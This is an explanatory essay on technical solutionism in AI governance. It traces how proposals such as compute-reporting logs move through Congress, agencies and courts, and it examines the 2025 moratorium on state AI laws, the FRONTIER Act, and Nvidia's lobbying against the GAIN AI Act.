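# Political and Bureaucratic Judgment and Technical Solutionism in AI Governance Proposals

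## What is technical solutionism, and how does a proposal become an enforced rule?

Technical solutionism is the habit of treating a political or institutional problem as solved once someone has designed a technical mechanism that works. The habit matters in AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Technical researchers write many of the proposals in this field. Some of these researchers belong to the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, advocates and funders whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Typical proposals include chips that report which country they are in, tests that a model must pass before release, and hidden marks that identify machine-written text.

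An engineer can judge such a mechanism by whether it would work, but a sound design can still fail to become an enforced rule if it lacks either political feasibility or implementation capacity. Political feasibility is the likelihood that a government will adopt the proposal, given who gains, who loses and who can block it. Implementation capacity is the staff, money, legal authority, data and skills that an agency needs to carry out a rule.

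### From the "technological fix" to solutionism

The older phrase for technical solutionism is "technological fix". Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, traces it to 1965 and to Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project.

Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that society finds unacceptable, so solving it means persuading all of them to change. Solving an engineering problem takes far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, Weinberg argued, mobilizing the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. He therefore asked how many social problems engineers could turn into technical ones. For example, an intrauterine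 device requires a woman to be motivated only once, rather than every day as the contraceptive pill does. Safer cars protect people even if they keep driving drunk. Nuclear-powered desalination would bring Southern California more water without requiring residents to give up their lawns.

The Manhattan Project is an unusually favorable example for the argument, though. Roosevelt was a wartime president who could spend in secret, and few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. Weinberg knew that ordinary policy has no such shortcut. He granted his critics that fixes are often temporary, that they create new problems as they solve old ones, and that "to put a technological fix into effect requires a positive social action". In Johnston's account, the idea was contentious because of the stronger claim that engineering solutions may be innately superior even for problems that people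 traditionally regard as social or political.

The writer Evgeny Morozov brought the term "solutionism" into technology criticism from architecture and urban planning, where it was already an insult. In a passage of his 2013 book that Policy Options reprinted, he applied it to people who recast complicated social situations as neatly defined problems with computable answers. He argued that they had never examined the situation, so even a fix that worked could solve the wrong problem. In a talk that spring, published as Morozov and Myers, *To Save Everything, Click Here*, he gave the example of a phone app that counts a person's steps and urges more walking, when the person may walk little because there is nowhere to go except the mall and the highway. He predicted that policymakers would like the app anyway because it requires so little of them.

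A month later the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, pressed Morozov on whether people are solutionist by nature. He agreed that solutionism is part of ordinary problem-solving but said that the spread of cheap sensors, smartphones and social networks was new. It is easy to call anyone who has built something a solutionist, and Morozov admitted that he had judged one group of enthusiasts, people who track their own health data, by their manifestos without spending time with them. Schüll had spent time with them and found them more reflective than he allowed.

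The failing in AI governance is narrower than the one Morozov describes. A researcher may define the problem well and design a mechanism that would solve it, but still treat adoption and enforcement as details for someone else to work out. Researchers in the field have warned against this. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues list dozens of open technical problems, including how to verify the location of chips, and state that solving all of them would not solve AI governance.

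### What a working mechanism adds

Weinberg's defence of the technological fix is still sound. He wrote that technology would never replace social engineering but would give the social engineer "broader options" and more time. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues make a modern version of this argument, in which a tool that makes models robust against malicious modification, for example, could add to the options for preventing misuse.

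Lawmakers also make the opposite mistake and write rules that depend on tools nobody has built. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of the technology. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when the computation used to train a model passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required companies to report plans to train powerful models. No method existed to verify whether a company was training a large model, so the EU and the US both depended on companies to report themselves.

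Two arms control treaties had working verification technology, but only one took effect. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. According to *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, researchers had developed the treaty's verification methods before negotiators raised the subject. The work had no effect for some time, until politics shifted and opened what political scientists call a policy window. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has more than 300 monitoring stations, which identified all six North Korean nuclear tests, according to *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on coordinating solar geoengineering. Engineers could supply detection, but the treaty has never entered into force because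 several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses the hope that verification could be a catalyst for AI agreements too, though many of the mechanisms it describes are still only proposals.

### One imaginary bill in Congress

Suppose researchers fill the gap in the 2023 order by inventing a tamper-evident log of how much computation a training run uses. They then publish a paper recommending that every developer above some threshold file its log with the US Commerce Department.

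An idea can fail at this stage simply because nobody takes it up. The paper probably ends with the protocol and the threshold. A congressional office also needs to know which companies must file, who reads the filings, what the penalty is for a false filing, and which existing law the bill would amend.

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so the researchers need a sponsor, ideally one on the committee that will receive it, and then cosponsors, ideally from both parties. Any office can decline, and technical papers seldom include a reason why a particular member, given the voters and employers back home, should spend time on the subject. A bill also lapses if it has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced.

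The presiding officer of the chamber then refers the bill to a committee according to its subject. A training-log bill might go to Energy and Commerce in the House. A bill about exported chips would go to Foreign Affairs in the House and to Banking in the Senate. Framing a proposal as a safety, trade or security measure can determine which chair controls it, and few researchers choose their wording with that in mind. The chair can stop the bill without giving a reason, because a bill is effectively killed if committee leaders hold no hearing on it, according to ProQuest's *Stage 3*, a guide to this part of the process. A majority of House members can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, but they seldom do.

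If the chair takes it up, the committee holds a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Davis and Rybicki (2023) explain in *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* that a committee may report a bill with a substitute that proposes an entirely different text. The training-log bill might come out with a threshold so high that it covers nobody, or with a study in place of the filing duty. At this point the sponsor must know which provisions the mechanism needs to work and which can be dropped. Most papers present only the complete design, with no fallback.

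After markup, a bill often departs from the orderly path shown in civics textbooks. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) says the path is rarely predictable and notes that party leaders usually plan and coordinate action in each chamber. In the House, the majority leadership decides what reaches the floor. In the Senate, a single objection can prevent quick passage, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. Even a modest bill that no one opposes can fail because it never gets floor time.

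A sponsor can avoid a separate fight for floor time by attaching the training log proposal to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes every year or can hardly refuse to pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy each year. But this gives the leaders of the armed services committees power over the proposal, and the chair of the committee that would otherwise have handled the subject may object to losing it. A researcher who hasn't considered which bill could carry the proposal has left out an important practical question.

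Both chambers must pass identical text. Where their versions differ, a conference committee or, more often, a small group of committee and party leaders negotiates a single one. A provision that only one chamber adopted is easy to trade away and can be dropped without a recorded vote. The negotiators will ask what its sponsor would accept in exchange. The original paper doesn't rank its recommendations, and the people who wrote it are unlikely to be in the room.

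Finally, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The president cannot strike out single provisions, which protects a small measure inside a large must-pass bill. White House staff therefore raise objections earlier, while negotiators can still drop the provision. At signing, the training log proposal is only about halfway to becoming an enforced rule, though researchers tend to treat the signature as the end of the process, if they mention it at all.

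### From statute to enforced rule

An authorization permits a programme and may name a sum, but only an appropriation, written by different committees in a separate bill, supplies the money. Congress could authorize $20 million a year for reading training logs and appropriate nothing. When it fails to agree on new spending bills, it usually passes a stopgap that continues last year's funding and generally allows no new programmes. The members who can leave the programme unfunded in these ways may never have taken a view on AI. Papers that estimate what a mechanism would cost developers often omit what it would cost the government.

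The statute will also leave much unsaid, and the agency that it names must fill in the rest. Two bodies in the Commerce Department recur in AI proposals:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes, licenses and enforces US export controls.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests AI models and works on voluntary standards within the standards agency NIST; it has no power to regulate.

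In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, responds to them and issues a final version, and the White House reviews important rules along the way. Congress has exempted export-control rules from most of that procedure, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move faster than most regulators. Agency leaders can still stall a rule at any point, the White House can send it back, and Congress can repeal it. Companies also file comments on how terms are defined. "Training run" may be clear enough in a paper, but regulators have to specify whether it includes fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, and which firm must report the run when one company rents computers from another.

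A president can act by executive order without Congress, but executive orders are less durable than laws. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its reporting requirements, in January 2025. Memoranda to federal agencies are just as easy to reverse. A 2024 memorandum introduced a requirement that agencies tell people when AI has affected them, and its April 2025 replacement dropped it (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*).

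Enforcement needs people who read the logs, notice when one is false, prove it and impose a penalty. A rule can fail at this stage without anyone voting against it if the agency has no inspectors. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Some of the others may have been implemented without a public record, but all 45 were binding, a stage most proposals never reach. Gaikwad and colleagues also propose a useful test, called handoff, which involves naming the later statute, budget line, agency rule or contract clause that will enforce each commitment. Technical papers commonly specify how to detect a violation but not how the rule will be enforced.

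Companies can also sue. They might argue that the agency exceeded its authority under the statute, ignored evidence in the comments, or violated the constitutional protection of speech by compelling disclosure. A judge can suspend the rule while the case runs. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, which makes vague drafting riskier. Research papers rarely specify the legal authority for the mechanisms they propose.

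A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter. It may do so expressly, in a clause, or by implication when the two conflict. Congress can also write a federal minimum that lets states go further. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a count in which state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, and at the time of their paper Congress had not preempted those laws. A single clause could therefore determine whether the training-log bill adds to state law or replaces it. Supporters of the log might split over that clause, though it doesn't affect how the log works.

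### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, the Commission, which is the executive, proposes nearly all laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then amend the text and must agree on it; for the AI Act this took from 2021 to 2024. Much of the technical content comes later, in standards that the Commission asks European standards bodies to write, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Someone promoting a technical mechanism may therefore gain more from working in a standards committee than in Parliament. In the United Kingdom, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, so a bill that ministers back usually passes. The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them for good. Ministers then fill in much of the detail through regulations.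 Proposals that fail tend to fail before a bill exists, when a department declines to sponsor them, the Treasury declines to fund them, or the government gives the parliamentary time to something else.

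## Who has to support an AI proposal before it can pass?

Many people in Congress can stop a bill, but most of them try only when it would hurt someone they answer to. The political scientist James Q. Wilson suggested guessing who will object by asking whether a rule's benefits and its costs each fall on a small group or on the public at large. A small group with a lot at stake will follow the proposal closely and remember how each member voted, while millions of people who each gain or lose a little mostly won't notice.

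In the late 1970s, Wilson sent students to study regulatory agencies to test economic theories he doubted, chiefly "capture", the idea that industries end up controlling their regulators. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a reference site, he developed his own theory most fully in the last chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book he edited. His two questions produce four cases. The examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching slide.

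| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The public | Majoritarian politics | Increases in welfare |
| A small group | The public | Client politics | River and harbor projects |
| A small group | Another small group | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications |
| The public | A small group | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes |

Safety rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, belong in the last row. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026. Its full set of duties would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Scott Franklin, one of its Republican cosponsors, said that it covers only a "handful of companies", according to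 Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those companies know what the bill would cost them. The public would benefit if the bill prevented a disaster, but voters rarely thank anyone for a disaster that didn't happen.

Wilson used the word "entrepreneurial" because such a rule needs someone who can rouse the public, usually after a scandal or an accident, and make opposition embarrassing. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s is the standard example.

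*A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* cautions that the scheme is not a robust theory for predicting outcomes. The scheme also classifies changes in policy, as Gustavsson (1980) pointed out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* when he compared it with Theodore Lowi's rival scheme. That makes it more useful for following a bill, because one added clause can create new winners and losers and so move a proposal from one row to another. In AI policy, the clause that has done this most often is preemption of state law.

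### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. In theory this was client politics, because AI developers stood to gain a great deal while residents of every state would lose protections that their legislatures mostly hadn't written yet. The bill passed the House by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there and would have voted no.

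The bill used a procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed no Democratic votes. Reconciliation excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money. Reconciliation also allows a long series of amendment votes, in which a simple majority can strike a provision.

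By June the ban had opponents with something definite to lose, and the fight had become what Wilson calls interest-group politics. The ban would have stopped attorneys general from enforcing existing laws. Musicians had won a Tennessee law in 2024 against AI imitations of their voices. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress against the ban, and seventeen Republican governors later did the same.

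Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose signature issue was children's online safety, objected that the ban would stop states from protecting children. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise. The ban would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep laws on matters such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness.

The compromise lasted about a day. Children's safety groups gathered more than a hundred signatures urging Blackburn to reject it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis of the new text, whose exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A state law that makes chatbots safer for children does so by placing a burden on chatbots, so a company could argue in court that the exemption did not cover it. Blackburn withdrew her support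 on Monday evening and moved to strike the ban. The Senate agreed on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting to strike his own provision and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

One senator and one legal memo do not fully explain the ban's defeat. Several other Republicans, including Josh Hawley, had already come out against the ban, and if all 47 Democrats voted to strike it, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Blackburn may have been the fourth, but nobody can be sure that the ban would have passed with her support. The memo's effect is also hard to separate from that of the children's groups, who reached her in the same hours. The memo probably mattered because its argument was that the text would break a commitment she had made publicly. A well-argued memo on catastrophic risk would not have raised that conflict.

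Opposition to the ban was also smaller than the 99 votes against it suggest, because Republicans had no reason to go on record for the ban once it was going to lose. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again by November 2025.

That attempt also failed, and the White House turned to measures that needed no vote in Congress. In December President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The pressure still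 had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### Safety duties in exchange for preemption

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat who would back some form of preemption. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, had persuaded her to act. On June 4 they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. They argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

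Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes what each sponsor gave up. Obernolte, who had backed a ban with almost nothing in its place, agreed that frontier developers must publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits, and that CAISI could write rules. Trahan agreed to bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would keep their general laws on consumer protection and civil rights, and their rules on how people use AI.

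Trahan defended her side of the exchange in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She said that preemption without a meaningful federal standard is a moratorium, which she would not support. She wanted the preemption to expire so that Congress would have to revisit the law and judge whether it worked. Congress had never had to do this with Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

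Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the draft, along with two more House members from each party. The consumer group Public Citizen, the technology policy group Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, objected to the preemption. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who had co-chaired a House task force on AI with Obernolte, joined the other heads of a Democratic AI commission in saying the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue. Some companies disliked it too, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists industry among the opponents.

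Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group prominent in AI safety, objected to preemption, though it might have been expected to welcome the audits. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Twelve days after the draft appeared, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, predicting that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

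They had reason to worry. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, noted that "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption law, so nobody could say with confidence how broadly a court would read it. The draft would also have removed more state protection than it replaced. Trahan's own office said it would reach two California laws that have little to do with catastrophe, one on summaries of training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

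A safety bill without preemption burdens a few developers. Adding preemption gave some of the industry a reason to support the bill, but it also gave state officials and every group that relied on state law a reason to fight it. Those groups had defeated the moratorium a year earlier and still knew how to reach one another.

### Eleven bills and eight committees

The draft was also too broad. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and job training as well as model safety. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, and any of their chairs could have delayed it for reasons unrelated to safety or preemption. The sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee that handles its subject.

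This worked for the easy parts. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills referred to it, though Saxena's report is inconsistent about whether those were all 11 or only some of them. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The hard part became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two cosponsors from each party. It contains both the safety duties and the preemption, so the split left the central trade intact. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, after which leaders might recombine the pieces for a single floor vote in December.

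Sponsors rarely mention that splitting the package lets a member vote for the teacher training grants without accepting safety audits. If Congress never recombines the pieces, it could pass the popular ones and leave the FRONTIER Act in committee.

A special committee on AI would avoid some of this. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become Speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule one out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the incoming Democratic committee chairs have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Many of these chairs want more AI regulation, but through their own committees.

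### Could the opponents of preemption accept a narrower deal?

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht argues that AI safety groups trapped themselves by joining a broad alliance to defeat the moratorium. The alliance included both progressive Democrats and right-wing populists, which made it good at blocking proposals. But he thinks most of its members, including unions and child safety groups, would never give up state laws in return for narrow protection against catastrophic AI risk, so the safety groups can't accept a good deal when one appears. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, admits that he liked the June draft but thinks it would probably have failed anyway.

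The reaction to the draft fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because the draft wasn't a narrow deal. Bullock makes the best reply. He expects that most safety groups, and some others such as child safety advocates, would support or stay neutral on a bill that displaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced them with stronger federal versions. On this view, the opponents objected to how much they would have had to give up.

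The FRONTIER Act came closer to the deal Bullock described. Its sponsors limited preemption to new state obligations on outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still pass laws to protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. The official summary doesn't mention a three-year limit, so the narrower preemption may also have been permanent.

Safety groups were quick to support the bill. *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Now, praised it with reservations, as did the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on audits. The institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, which is reasonable because the first federal rules would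 take at least several months to write. A sponsor's press release includes only praise, so the absence of ARI, the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen could mean that they opposed the bill, were indifferent to it or were never asked to comment.

Leicht's claim therefore fails for the safety groups and remains open for everyone else. Unions care mostly about AI at work, and child safety groups about products that children use. The July text largely preserved states' power over both. That removed much of these groups' reason to oppose it but gave them no new reason to support it, so a sponsor can more realistically hope for neutrality than support. Neutrality may be enough, since a neutral union doesn't lobby members to vote no.

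Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who signed the June letter, comes close to endorsing this kind of division. At a panel on December 1, he said that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while Washington deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still objected to three years of preemption, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His own safety bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent early in 2026, but the bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it.

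The alliance's second reply, which Leicht himself reports, is that the offer will keep improving the longer it waits. For six months it did. The June draft would have displaced any state law aimed at AI development, and the July bill limited this to three subjects. On November 19 Trahan published an outline under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. The alliance can't take all the credit, because an election came between the second and third versions. Waiting also has drawbacks while the federal government is suing states, as Colorado found.

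### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

The Democrats' victory in November changed whose support the bill needs. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Her version would weaken preemption, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. She has not released the full text.

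A federal floor addresses most of the alliance's complaint but takes away much of what the industry was getting. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, says that preemption isn't an end in itself and that companies want one consistent national standard. A floor doesn't provide one, because California could still require more than Congress does. Trahan's rewrite would return the bill to Wilson's entrepreneurial case, with a few rich firms bearing the cost and getting little in exchange.

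The July bill contained another concession that developers might value. In June the administration had used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, but only with written reasons, a time limit and a right to a hearing. This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. After the Fable 5 withdrawal, developers may accept some audits in return for a predictable procedure. Whether they would accept that procedure in place of full preemption is unclear, and the rewritten bill may not include it.

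The House had not passed the bill by early December, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. In the new House, Democrats could pass it alone, so Trahan would not need Obernolte's vote. In the Senate, they would be four votes short of 60 even if every Democrat agreed, so she would still need Republican senators. She would also need the support of President Trump, who could veto the bill and has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

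## What can lobbying and campaign money change?

A company that expects a rule to be expensive can spend money against it, mainly by paying lobbyists to talk to officials or by paying for election advertising. In the United States, a firm that lobbies the federal government must report each quarter how much it spent and which subjects it raised. It may not give money to a candidate for Congress, but it can fund a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. Advocates of AI regulation have used the same methods.

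### What lobbyists do

A House member may employ only 18 permanent staff to cover every subject and help constituents, so the aide who covers AI usually covers several other subjects too. A lobbyist can offer that aide facts, arguments and a finished draft amendment. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that corporate lobbying money typically pays for this kind of advice and drafting. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued that lobbyists spend much of their effort on members who already agree with them, because the help lets a busy ally do more but doesn't change a member's mind.

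Lobbyists often know government offices from having worked in them. Nvidia (2026), which designs the leading AI chips, reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026. Four of the five lobbyists it listed had worked in government. One had been legislative director to Michael McCaul, who for part of that time chaired the House committee that handles export controls.

Lobbyists can also ask leaders to remove a clause, ideally while negotiators are reconciling the House and Senate versions of a bill. The White House and other parts of the administration typically lobby for final changes to the annual defence bill at this stage, according to the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. A company that has won over the president's advisers can therefore have its request made by someone the negotiators can't easily ignore.

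Campaign money can make a vote hurt a legislator at the next election. The model is Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 opposing candidates who were against the cryptocurrency industry's preferred rules and supporting the industry's allies in both parties. If other members of Congress fear being targeted too, the threat works without further spending. Its effect is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that a nervous member chose not to sponsor.

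### What the money buys

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues in Washington over four years. Policy had not changed on about three in five of them by the end. The side with more money was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted. Their explanation is that existing policy already reflects earlier fights in which wealthy interests took part, so those interests mostly need to keep things as they are. The study covers the years around 2000, before super PACs existed, but opponents can still stop a bill at any of its many stages.

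Money has a clearer effect on access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) reported an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given to campaigns. They randomly varied whether each office learned that the members were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

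Industry doesn't always benefit from the advantage of the status quo. In the fight over the 2025 moratorium, AI developers wanted a change and lost. But most safety proposals create a duty that didn't exist before, so their sponsors usually start at a disadvantage.

### The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the defence bill (Congressional Record, *SA 3714*, 2025). It would have applied to companies seeking a licence to sell advanced AI chips to countries under a full US arms embargo, such as China, or to other "countries of concern". A seller would have had to publish the price and quantity of the planned sale, wait at least 15 business days for American buyers to come forward, and serve them first. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that the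 sale wouldn't create one, and that foreign buyers weren't getting better terms. BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification.

The bill didn't ban sales to China, but its sponsors believed that demand for the chips far exceeded supply. If they were right, few sellers could have truthfully signed the certificate while the shortage lasted.

Banks called the GAIN AI Act "simply an American first amendment", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Safety advocates supported the bill too. Americans for Responsible Innovation stressed in its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) that the bill placed no restrictions on exports to allies. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips, also supported the bill, which would have put them at the front of the queue. In Wilson's terms,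 this was interest-group politics, with a few large firms on each side.

Nvidia replied that the bill was unnecessary, because the company would not deprive American customers of chips, and that the bill would restrict global competition. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* made an independent case against the bill, arguing that its certification requirement would damage the worldwide market for American chips. The bill would also have given BIS only 90 days to write rules defining a backlog and to set up a website where American buyers could claim chips.

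Roger Wicker, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the bill into his manager's amendment, a bundle of changes that leaders expect to pass without a fight. By late September David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was urging Senate Republicans to drop GAIN, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed the defence bill in October with GAIN still in it, but the House version didn't contain it. In November Banks and Warren introduced GAIN as a standalone bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3150* (2025), with four more sponsors, including the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer.

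On December 3 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and key lawmakers in Washington. The Straits Times reported that week, in *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*, that negotiators had left GAIN out of the final bill. Huang called the decision "wise". The omission meant that no member had to vote against giving American companies priority, which would have been hard to explain.

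A year after his bill's defeat, Senator Banks told Huang, who was testifying before the Senate Banking Committee, that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Nvidia's reported lobbying spending rose sharply as the bill advanced, from $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). It was about $1.4 million in the fourth. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the whole year at $4.9 million, so Banks's figure is close to everything Nvidia reported for 2025. The reports don't divide the money by bill. Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site, quotes the fourth-quarter filing, which covers the defence bill along with energy, quantum computing and workforce development. Nvidia therefore probably spent well below $5 million on GAIN alone, though no public record gives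 the amount.

Money alone also can't explain the result. Amazon reported $17.9 million of lobbying in 2025 and Microsoft $9.4 million, together more than five times Nvidia's total, and both wanted GAIN to pass. They lobbied on many subjects, though, and may have cared less about this one. Nvidia also benefited because the House had never adopted the provision and the White House already wanted to sell more American chips abroad. Weeks later the administration allowed sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, has pointed out that Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards the White House ballroom came months before that approval. The timing doesn't prove an exchange, but such a gift would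 be five times larger than a year of Nvidia's reported lobbying.

Nvidia tried again in 2026 and has so far failed. Early in the year the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip exports more directly, over Sacks's opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. In September Nvidia and its rival AMD asked the administration to get chip restrictions dropped from the next defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. By December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to keep the restrictions in, along with the Chip Security Act on location verification, though the defence bill still had to pass.

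Nvidia was spending more than it had the year before, so a lack of money doesn't explain the change. One difference was that Trump himself had said China shouldn't get Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The new bill would block those chips for at least 18 months. Another difference was a November scandal linking Huang to a Singapore company under investigation for export violations. Even so, some companies won concessions on a third measure, which covers chipmaking equipment. An earlier draft would have stopped firms such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing certain machines in China, but the negotiated version allows it with US permission.

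### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Lobbying by the AI developers has grown quickly. The 2025 figures below come from Axios, and the 2026 figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

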